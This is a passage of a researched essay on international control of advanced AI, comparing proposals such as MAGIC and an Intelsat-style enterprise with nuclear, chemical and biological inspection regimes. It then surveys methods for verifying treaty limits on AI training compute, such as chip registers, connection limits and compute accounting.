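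Zaidi and Dafoe's nine lessons are mainly about how governments come to consider such a plan. The lessons don't specify which kind of international body a leading state would accept, or how to schedule the handover. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that they have only one case, and far better sources for the American side than for the Soviet one.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI may be harder to control internationally than nuclear technology. Governments owned nuclear technology from the start, whereas private companies develop AI and already sell it around the world. Additional nuclear weapons add little military value once a country can be sure of retaliating, but AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. People in 1946 had also seen nuclear weapons destroy two cities, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. However, Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021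 that agreement might be easier now because today's great powers understood each other better and had less opposed interests than the superpowers of 1946. The claim about interests looks more doubtful since the United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in 2022.

### Euratom, an owner with few powers

Six European states accepted international ownership of nuclear material in 1957, eleven years after Baruch's speech. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom Treaty, which set up the European Atomic Energy Community. Article 86 makes "special fissile materials", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, the property of the Community, whoever produces or imports them.

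Article 87 then gives governments and companies that lawfully hold the material most of the rights an owner would normally have. They have an unlimited right to use and consume it, provided they follow the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and health. A power company can buy enriched uranium and use it up in its reactor, while the Community remains the owner on paper and keeps an account of who holds what.

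The Community's practical powers come mostly from other articles. A supply agency has the right to conclude supply contracts and a first option on material produced in member states. Inspectors check that users handle the material as they declared they would. If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the Commission can put it under outside administration for up to four months or take the material away. Ownership does have some legal effect. In 1978 the European Court of Justice ruled that member states could not join a convention on protecting nuclear material without the Community, partly because of the Community's property rights.

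The Euratom treaty didn't stop France from testing an atomic bomb in February 1960, because it doesn't forbid weapons. Community ownership covers only material subject to the treaty's safeguards, and Article 84 exempts material that a state is specially processing for defence or has placed in a military establishment. Natural uranium is also outside Community ownership, and France made its first plutonium in reactors that ran on it. The exemptions were deliberate. Jean Monnet, the French architect of European integration, had campaigned for a purely peaceful Euratom, but the French government insisted on keeping the option to build nuclear weapons.

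Euratom therefore lacks the most important feature of the 1946 plan, under which the Atomic Development Authority would have possessed the material and operated the plants. Euratom only holds legal title to material that others possess. An AI treaty that declared every frontier model common property but left the weights with the companies that trained them would similarly change very little.

### International projects for AI

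*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the closest AI equivalent to the Atomic Development Authority. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Member states would jointly support a single, highly secure institution to develop advanced AI. They would enforce a worldwide moratorium on all other such development, including large training runs, and share the benefits fairly among themselves. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. The paper explicitly does not address whether the moratorium is politically feasible or what rules would enforce it, and these issues were most of what defeated the 1946 plan.

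The "CERN for AI" proposals are much less restrictive. CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva, founded in 1954, where member states share machines that few of them could afford alone. Its convention bars military work and requires it to publish its results. Any country may still build its own accelerator. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, compared a plan for AI "gigafactories" to CERN. These would be public-private data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, open to European scientists and companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggested a joint safety research project that would give outside researchers large amounts of computing power and access to leading models.

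Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, proposed a third model in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat began in 1964 as a jointly owned system of communications satellites. Its members invested in it, voted roughly in proportion to their shares and earned a return. The United States started with about 61 per cent of the shares, so it kept control while sharing ownership and decisions with its allies. Forethought argues that Intelsat is a better guide than a physics laboratory or a bomb project because AGI will mainly have commercial uses.

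| | Who would own the chips and models | Who could use them | What is forbidden outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MAGIC** | The consortium, supported by member states | The consortium develops them, and members share the benefits | All other development of advanced general-purpose AI |
| **CERN-style laboratory** | The laboratory or a public-private partnership | Researchers, and in some versions companies, from member countries | Nothing |
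| **Intelsat-style enterprise** | A joint enterprise, with shares based on investment | Members and paying customers | Depends on the agreement. Intelsat's members had to avoid doing it significant economic harm |

Only the MAGIC proposal would itself impose a limit. A CERN-style laboratory could make a limit more acceptable by giving countries another way to benefit from AI, but it could add one more competitor to the race.

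A monopoly would bring the "red light" to AI, but so would the compute cap proposed by Scher and colleagues, which doesn't require common ownership. Common ownership adds an expert body that continues lawful work at the frontier. That should help the inspectors stay competent, and it gives members something in return for stopping their own projects.

### Stolen weights

In the 1946 plan, spreading plants among countries protected members because a seizure would be visible and making a bomb would still take months. A theft of model weights, however, may go unnoticed because the owner still has the original. The two-terabyte model in the earlier example would take about 27 minutes to send over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and the thief could start using it almost at once on suitable chips.

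In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues described 38 ways to steal weights and judged that no developer could yet protect them against a determined effort by the most capable states. Each additional country with a copy would add people with access and buildings to guard. An international project would also have to employ people from rival countries, some of whom might work for their home countries' intelligence services.

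Engineers could slow a thief down by limiting how fast data can leave the building. At one megabit a second, the same file would take about 185 days to copy, which would give guards a good chance of noticing and is much closer to the warning time Baruch had in mind. But a line that slow carries only about 125,000 characters of text a second, enough to serve several hundred users at once but not the whole population of the member states. The limit would therefore suit a research laboratory better than a project meant to share its benefits widely.

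Members could also encrypt the stored weights and divide the key so that, for example, four of five governments had to agree before anyone could load the model. A host government that seized the data centre would then have the chips but might not have a usable model. This protection is weaker while the model is running, because the chips need unencrypted weights and whoever controls the building can try to extract them.

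### Concentrated power

The Atomic Development Authority would have had a monopoly on something few people used directly, whereas a consortium with the only frontier models could come to supply much of the world's science, software and military analysis. Whoever controlled the consortium might gain more power than any government has now, and people outside it would have no rival product.

The voting rules would therefore matter a great deal. An American majority, as in Intelsat's early years, would reassure Washington but give Beijing a strong reason to stay out. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for most of the Cold War and founded a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971. Giving each great power a veto instead would make it hard for one of them to take over the project, but would also let a single member stop it from acting.

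In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio favoured a network of publicly funded laboratories in several democracies over one centre, to avoid a single point of failure. Several laboratories could check one another's work, and a takeover would be harder. But weights could be stolen from more places, so reducing either the risk of takeover or the risk of theft tends to increase the other. Dividing the encryption key reduces both risks up to a point, but the members would still have to agree on what to use the models for.

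### Why the leaders might refuse

In 1946 the United States government owned its atomic plants, so it could have handed them over. The chips and models that an AI consortium would need belong mostly to companies. If the American government took them, the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation, and the companies would demand a price that reflected their expected profits. Intelsat avoided this problem because it started when there was little satellite industry to buy out.

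The companies could instead become contractors or shareholders in the project. That would lower their resistance and give the consortium the researchers it needs, but it would also give the companies influence over the body meant to restrain them. Ho and colleagues raise a related worry that joint safety laboratories might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most dangerous systems.

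The leading governments would have reasons to refuse. The United States would give up a lead that many of its officials consider essential, in return for a share in a project that China could spy on. China might suspect that the project would keep it in second place. A census of chips would probably have to come first, as the survey of uranium did in Baruch's plan, so China would disclose what it had while American companies kept training. Both countries could disclose at the same time, which would be fairer than the 1946 sequence, but they would still have to agree on when the companies must stop and who would hold the existing models until the consortium could keep them safe.

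## Inspection in nuclear, chemical and biological treaties

Barnard and colleagues concluded in 1946 that inspectors could not police atomic plants that rival countries ran for themselves. Governments tried it anyway, and countries without nuclear weapons now run their own reactors and fuel plants while the IAEA keeps track of the nuclear material inside. American and Soviet officers later counted each other's missiles. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical factories around the world, but there is still no inspectorate for biological weapons.

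### Accounting for nuclear material

IAEA safeguards are a form of stocktaking. A state tells the agency how much uranium and plutonium it has in all its peaceful activities and supplies the design of each plant that handles them. The plant's operator records all the material that comes in and goes out. Inspectors compare these records with the state's reports, then verify the material itself by counting items, weighing containers, measuring radiation and sending samples to a laboratory.

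IAEA inspectors look for losses of nuclear material large enough to matter. The agency's safeguards glossary sets a "significant quantity" for each material, which is roughly the amount that might be enough for one bomb, allowing for waste in processing. For plutonium, it is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction), it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. For less enriched uranium, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

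The main calculation is the material balance:

MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

PB is the stock at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the stock that the operator measures at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,200 and ships 1,150. It should have 450 left, but the final count finds 446, so

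MUF = 400 + 1,200 − 1,150 − 446 = 4 kilograms

At a reactor, where the material is in fuel assemblies that inspectors can count, the balance should be exactly zero. The balance for powders and liquids is rarely zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and every instrument has an error. Suppose the standard error of this factory's balance is 3 kilograms, and the agency investigates only a shortfall above a threshold that an honest factory would exceed one year in 20. The threshold is then 4.9 kilograms, so the missing 4 kilograms would not prompt an investigation. If the operator had taken 8 kilograms, the shortfall would exceed the threshold about 85 per cent of the time.

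Large plants are much harder to check this way. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If the error on that balance were 1 per cent, or 80 kilograms, the same rule would detect the loss of 8 kilograms only about 6 per cent of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm when nothing was missing.

The size of a significant quantity is also in dispute. The uranium figures date from the agency's first glossary, of 1980, according to the physicist Edwin Lyman, quoted in Moore's *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). Critics from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argue in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. By their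 figures, one bomb would need about 1 kilogram of plutonium, and the fuel factory's balance would detect the loss of that amount less than 10 per cent of the time.

The agency's inspectors therefore supplement the arithmetic by putting numbered seals on containers and reactor cores and mounting cameras over storage pools. If they find a broken seal, the operator has to explain it and they measure the contents again. The glossary also lists tricks that inspectors must expect, such as dummy fuel assemblies, or material borrowed from another plant for the length of a visit. Inspectors can catch the borrowing by visiting both plants at the same time.

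How often IAEA inspectors visit depends on how quickly a state could turn its nuclear material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for the same material in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Its traditional goal was to check unused bomb-grade material about once a month, which is too slow if the material is already metal. Cameras that transmit pictures to the agency can partly compensate for this.

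Each year the agency reports a conclusion for each state. In 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities, according to the IAEA (2025), and it reached conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have much lighter duties. Each offers a list of facilities, and the agency chooses which of those to inspect.

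### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and confirmed that the declared fuel was there. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had no reason to enter. The programme became known only in 1991, during the much stricter inspections that the Security Council imposed after the war.

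The stocktaking had been accurate, but it covered only what Iraq had declared. Iraq's agreement already applied to all its nuclear material, declared or not, so the IAEA had the legal mandate to look for undeclared material but lacked the information and access to do so. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997.

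A state that accepts the protocol also reports on its uranium mines, nuclear research, exports of specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit other locations at 24 hours' notice, or a building on a site they are already inspecting at two hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that detect single particles of uranium. In 2003, inspectors used this method to find enriched uranium at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, although Iran had renovated the building before letting them take samples. The finding contradicted Iran's statement that it had not enriched uranium there.

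The Additional Protocol is voluntary. By June 2025, the IAEA counted 144 states where it was in force. Iran began applying it in 2016 and stopped in 2021. For states that have the protocol, the agency can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. In 2024, the IAEA drew this conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a protocol. The conclusion means that inspectors evaluated all the information available to them and found no sign of diversion or hidden work. Its wording is stronger than the evidence can support, because inspectors would reach the same conclusion if a hidden plant left no sign.

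### Counting missiles

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other directly. They first exchanged lists of every missile and launcher the treaty banned, with their locations, technical data and site diagrams. Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check this information and watched the missiles being destroyed. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991.

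After that, each side could make up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five. A team named the site it wanted to see only after landing at an agreed airport, and the hosts then had nine hours to take the team there. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked vehicles leaving the gate, because the factory made a permitted missile with a stage that resembled part of a banned one. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

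The two governments also used national technical means, their own satellites and other intelligence tools, and promised not to interfere with each other's. They could use satellites to search for missiles at unlisted sites, while inspectors could check inside buildings and under covers. The lists made both methods more useful, because even one banned missile at an unlisted site was a breach.

The START treaties set caps, so inspectors had to count warheads as well. Under New START, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When a team reached a missile base, the hosts told it how many warheads each missile carried. The team chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose section. The warheads were under covers, so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

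A few such checks can deter much cheating. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors checked ten missiles chosen at random over a year, the chance of finding at least one false declaration would be 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65 per cent. The checks provide little information about warheads in storage, which New START did not limit.

Both systems depended on continued access. The INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. When the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, it had to rely on its own intelligence, much of which it was reluctant to publish. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and had not resumed when the treaty expired in February 2026.

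### Challenge inspections

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. Missile inspectors had no such power. Challenge inspections are needed because a state would be unlikely to hide weapons at a declared site. The OPCW's routine inspections, about 6,600 by October 2017, cover only those sites.

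The OPCW's Executive Council has 12 hours to block a request for a challenge inspection that it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Blocking a request takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Asada, 2006) points out that members who abstain or stay away in effect support the inspection. Great powers have no veto, and even a determined group of allies would struggle to gather 31 votes.

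Once the team arrives, the inspected state has more control. It gets at least 12 hours' notice of the arrival and can then dispute the boundary of the site. Inspectors may have to wait 108 hours after landing before they enter, so the state can have about five days between notice and entry. While they wait, inspectors can watch the exits and take air and soil samples just outside the boundary. Inside, "managed access" lets the state remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers unrelated to chemical weapons. It must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has covered is not used for chemical weapons. Asada cites experts who think five days is too short to clean a reaction vessel of every trace of a nerve agent. If they are right, the delay matters less than whether inspectors can reach the vessel.

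Some negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention expected three or four requests for challenge inspections a year, according to *The First Review Conference of the CWC* (Mathews, 2006), but members made none in the convention's first 25 years. The United States suspected several members of cheating but preferred to raise its concerns with them privately. A request must include the information behind the suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. China, Iran and Russia have also argued that the accuser must exhaust consultations first, although under Article IX consultations do not affect the right to an inspection.

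Another risk is that an inspection finds nothing, as happened in Syria. From 2017 the OPCW inspected the Barzah research centre near Damascus on the Council's orders, outside the challenge procedure. Syria delayed the first visit on security grounds, and the team got in more than five weeks after Syria received notice and did not see every area. The two inspections in 2017 found no violations of the treaty. In April 2018, after a chlorine attack on the town of Douma, the United States and its allies hit Barzah with 76 missiles.

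Greengarden (2020) argues in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the governments that attacked Syria should have demanded a challenge inspection instead. He reasons that if their intelligence was good enough to choose targets, it was good enough to define the area to be inspected. That is fair, but Syria would still have had days to move cylinders of chlorine, which has many lawful uses. Another report finding no violation would have helped Assad and his Russian allies, and no rule could have made a government at war keep the inspectors safe.

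Syria had kept part of its programme. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the declared weapons were thought to be gone by 2016, but later OPCW investigations proved that Syria had broken the treaty. Much of the remaining evidence emerged only after Assad fell. In August 2025, chemical weapons experts from his regime gave information about a site holding undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026).

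In a book reviewed by NDU Press (2018), Busch and Pilat criticise the IAEA and the OPCW for not using all their powers, including special and challenge inspections. The reviewer replies that using them all might take the two organisations further than their members want. For the OPCW the criticism is misdirected, since only a member state can demand a challenge inspection. Members still choose milder steps. For example, in its *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026), the UK government pressed Russia to answer questions under Article IX's clarification procedure, which gives a state ten days to reply and does not involve an inspection.

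### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic stations could detect many underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the Americans asked for seven. Earlier American proposals had gone as high as 20. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had already told the Soviets that two to four would be enough, but the Americans denied this.

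The two sides never resolved their disagreement. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Both countries continued testing underground for decades.

Neither number of inspections, three or seven, came from a technical calculation. Suppose the stations recorded 50 unexplained tremors a year, one of which was a secret test, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would find the test 6 per cent of the time, and seven would find it 14 per cent. If better instruments cut the unexplained tremors to ten, the chances would rise to 30 and 70 per cent. These hypothetical figures suggest that better seismology would have helped either government more than four extra inspections.

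Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a test ban used the remaining doubt about detection. They stressed that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be to dig one unnoticed. Both points were correct, but scientific evidence could not settle how much risk to accept.

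The Soviet government saw inspections as an opportunity for spying. Khrushchev would accept no more than three visits a year, while many American senators thought even seven were too few. From 1976, scientists from many countries spent two decades developing and testing a shared monitoring system, which became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, but its seismic stations have detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.

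### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. Soon after signing the treaty in 1972, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed and produced biological weapons. At its height, the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and built factories that could produce tonnes of anthrax.

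In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States suspected an accident at a weapons plant, but the Biological Weapons Convention gave it no way to send inspectors. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Outside scientists could not visit the city until the 1990s, when they mapped the victims and found that most had been in a narrow band downwind of the plant on a single day.

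Western governments learned the scale of the programme from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute and fled to Britain in 1989. British and American teams then negotiated visits to several institutes, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

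Members of the convention began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. The draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, saying it would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories, and the talks collapsed. Daley also mentions disputes over export controls, which some developing countries wanted to loosen.

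The American objection about cheats had some merit, because a state can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and grow another from a small vial. But Biopreparat was too big to pass easily for a drug company. The teams that visited its institutes in 1991 saw equipment that was very hard to explain as medical research, including chambers for testing explosives with germs. Inspections might well have missed a small programme, but they could have made it much harder to run one as large as Biopreparat for nearly twenty years.

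### When inspection works

Inspectors have done best with objects that both sides can list, such as missiles. OPCW inspectors could verify the destruction of more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of it in 2023, because the stocks were in known depots. But a list covers only what a state puts on it, as Iraq showed. Inspectors can find undeclared weapons work only if it leaves a physical trace that lawful work would not.

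Uranium enrichment and some chemical weapons leave lasting traces. Greengarden mentions a forensic team that found sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after an attack. Chlorine disperses quickly and leaves very little. Anthrax lives naturally in soil, and a vaccine laboratory has good reason to keep it, so finding it may prove nothing.

Governments also have to be able to hide what inspectors don't need to see. A cover was enough to do this for a warhead, but a drug company often can't hide its secrets so easily, because the strain or process an inspector would want to sample may be its most valuable secret.

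These conditions aren't enough without political will. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all. The 1990s produced 17 new agreements with independent verification, and the 2000s none. They attribute the 1990s peak to a brief period of trust between rivals who both felt vulnerable. But the Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors in 1987, during the Cold War, and under the INF Treaty it accepted 20 short-notice visits a year where Khrushchev had offered three. Its new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to cut military spending. The visits were also less intrusive, because inspectors could go only to places on a list that the Soviet government had agreed in advance, rather than wherever the ground had shaken, as they would have in 1963.

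## Checking compliance with limits on AI

Inspectors can count AI chips much as they once counted missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is answering questions or training a forbidden model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides verification into two tasks: confirming that a state has described its declared computing accurately, and confirming that it has no undeclared computing large enough to break the limit. Before 1991, the IAEA accurately checked Iraq's declared nuclear activities but missed its undeclared weapons programme.

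*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists verification methods and estimates how long each would take to develop. The table uses these estimates and lists the methods in order, from the chip factory to the research team.

| What a verifier checks | What it measures | What a violator would have to hide | Time to develop |
|---|---|---|---|
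| New chips | Factory output, serial numbers, shipments | Unrecorded production or a missing delivery | Ownership register: under a year |
| Existing chips | Sales records, counts at declared sites | Chips it never declared, or moved later | Counts: under a year. Location signals from chips: 2–4 years |
| Undeclared data centres | Satellite images, power use, intelligence | A building, its power supply and its staff | Satellite search: under a year |
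| Use of declared chips | Connections, power draw, records of past work | A large block of unexplained chip time | Connection limits: under a year. Re-running work: 1–5 years. Secure monitoring devices: 2–5 years |
| Forbidden research | What researchers are working on | Everyone who knows about the project | Tracking key staff: under a year |

An estimate of "under a year" means the technology largely exists, not that any government has agreed to it. The longer estimates have not shrunk much since 2024. In 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on building checks into chips and still expected ideal versions to take another two to five years.

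### Counting chips

Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips. They depend on a few suppliers, especially for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a state would probably struggle for years to build a secret factory. Inspectors could watch production at the known factories and follow each chip to its buyer's data centre. Under the Scher draft, a state would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the treaty's technical body would have to approve the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

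Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because they are separate items with serial numbers, so an inventory should match the records exactly. An exact match is necessary because even a small percentage of a large stock is a lot of computing power. Suppose a country owns 5 million H100-equivalents and inspectors cannot find 1 per cent of them. At 40 per cent of full speed, those 50,000 chips could reach the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 14 hours, although a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take 58 days.

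Smuggling is a serious problem, and buyers already evade American export controls. A missing chip is hard to find because it emits nothing distinctive and looks much like other computer equipment. Scher and Thiergart propose recording every chip when it leaves the factory, so that the records would reveal a missing one even if nobody could find it. This would not help with chips already sold. Millions were in use by 2024, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of them.

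The Scher draft gives states 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, move it to a declared site and submit a register of chip types, quantities, locations and connections. States would then update the register every 90 days. To find the clusters, governments could require owners to report them, search distributors' sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. Finding the large sites might take days or weeks, but moving the smaller clusters could take longer if the declared sites lacked room.

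Once chips are at a declared site, an inspector can check a random sample of serial numbers. If 1 per cent of 100,000 chips had gone missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Small losses are much harder to find. If only 16 were missing, the inspector would need to check about 17,000 for the same chance. Cameras and guarded exits would therefore have to detect the small losses that sampling is likely to miss.

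Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than about 1,000 kilometres away. Several servers could narrow this to a region, but not to a building. The method works only if the key stays secret. Nvidia's H100 already has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would stay secret from a capable state that possessed the chip.

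A treaty also has to define an AI chip. Scher and Thiergart borrow the American export-control definition, which is based on a chip's performance, its performance relative to its size and whether the maker sells it for data centres. This leaves out most gaming chips, but Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, point out that the best gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. States could monitor those too, or require manufacturers to limit their AI performance. Exempting gaming chips would make the treaty much easier to run and spare ordinary owners from surveillance, but some AI work would go unmonitored. Scher and Thiergart expect that informants or intelligence agencies would notice anyone gathering gaming chips on a large scale.

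### Finding undeclared data centres

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart had more cautiously suggested that a search for buildings might work above 50,000. They calculated that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, about as much as 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data-centre power was used for work other than AI. Satellite images can show a large building with heavy cooling, but probably not what kind of chips are inside.

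How useful satellites are for checking a compute limit depends on how high the limit is. A developer with 10,000 H100s could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three days, so a treaty with that limit cannot rely on satellites. The same site would need eight years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, the highest limit among recent proposals. A looser treaty could therefore depend mostly on methods that states already use to watch each other, while the stricter Scher draft needs a nearly complete inventory of chips, backed by informants and challenge inspections.

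States might at least agree not to obstruct each other's satellites and sensors. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and seven against concealment, all in treaties between two states. Including such clauses in a treaty with many members would be new, but the United States and China could copy them into an agreement of their own.

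### What declared chips are doing

An inspector who finds 10,000 chips at a declared site must still check that they are not training a forbidden model. The simplest way to prove this is to switch the chips off, which is easy to confirm from the power supply. That might be acceptable in an emergency, but it would stop permitted work too. Inspectors could instead read all the code running on the chips. This needs little new technology, but few governments or companies would allow it.

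Limiting the connections between chips is less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips process different batches of data and repeatedly exchange the resulting corrections to the model's weights. A finished model that answers questions in text sends out far less data. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones between groups. For a model with a trillion weights, one set of corrections takes up about two terabytes. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second link would take about four and a half hours, so 100,000 exchanges would take around 50 years. The same link could carry text for a very large number of users.

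Scher and Thiergart think states could limit the data passing between groups of chips within a year, using existing equipment, cameras and inspections, without anyone reading code. This method works better for enforcing a high cap on training compute than a low one. A single group of 128 H100s would need 62 years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP but only about seven months to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, so inspectors enforcing the lower cap in the Scher draft would also have to monitor what happens inside each group. Newer training methods exchange data less often, so the parties would have to tighten the data limit over time, and a very tight limit would also interfere with AI uses that involve images and video.

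Power use is another clue to what chips are doing, because training a model and answering questions with it load them differently. This is weak evidence by itself, since a state could accept lower efficiency to hide its chips' activity. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting an inspector read the code briefly while recording the power draw of an approved task. The inspector would then monitor only the power, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed. They estimate that this method could be ready in under two years, although nobody knows how stable such patterns would be.

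Most proposals combine these methods in what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The operator declares what its chips have done, the verifier confirms as much of this as it can, and the two sides check whether the unconfirmed remainder is large enough to contain a violation. In 30 days, 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If inspectors confirm 95 per cent of these, the remainder is about half the draft's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. If they confirm 90 per cent, it is just over the limit. For 100,000 chips running for a year, inspectors would have to confirm more than 99.9 per cent. If the limit were 10<sup>26</sup>, about 92 per cent would be enough.

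Chips often repeat calculations to save memory instead of storing the results, which can make these sums inaccurate. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that nominally takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP while the chips perform 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference is five times the draft's limit, and it could be entirely innocent. Baker and colleagues outline ways to allow for repeated work, but under a strict limit the allowance would have to be extremely accurate.

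### Confirming a computation without seeing it

A verifier can test an operator's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. The operator keeps the data, the settings and regular saved copies of the weights. The verifier starts from one saved copy, repeats the next stretch of training and compares the resulting weights with the next saved copy. If an operator had falsified 5 per cent of 1,000 stretches, a verifier who repeated 60 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false stretch. The weights will not match exactly, because chips round numbers and may add them in a different order, so the two sides must agree beforehand how much difference to tolerate.

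No government would hand its AI models, data and code to a rival. Harack and colleagues propose a way around this that starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one number in a two-terabyte model would produce a completely different string, and nobody can practically reconstruct the model from its string or find a second file that produces the same string. A state could therefore send its rival the strings while keeping the files secret.

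Later the state would bring the actual files to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and still guarded. A computer there would recalculate the strings to confirm that these were the original files, then repeat parts of the training or run the verifier's tests. Both governments would see only the result, such as "below the limit". The verifier's tests could also stay secret. A test of whether a model can help build biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could prepare the model to pass.

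The strings prove that a file has not changed, but not that the chips used it. To establish that, both sides must trust the hardware that produces the strings. One option is confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that lets them run agreed code on data that neither party can see. Companies designed it for commercial customers, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it would be unwise to assume it could withstand an attack by the United States or China. A rival may also suspect the manufacturer of building in a backdoor, and inspectors cannot examine all of an advanced chip without destroying it.

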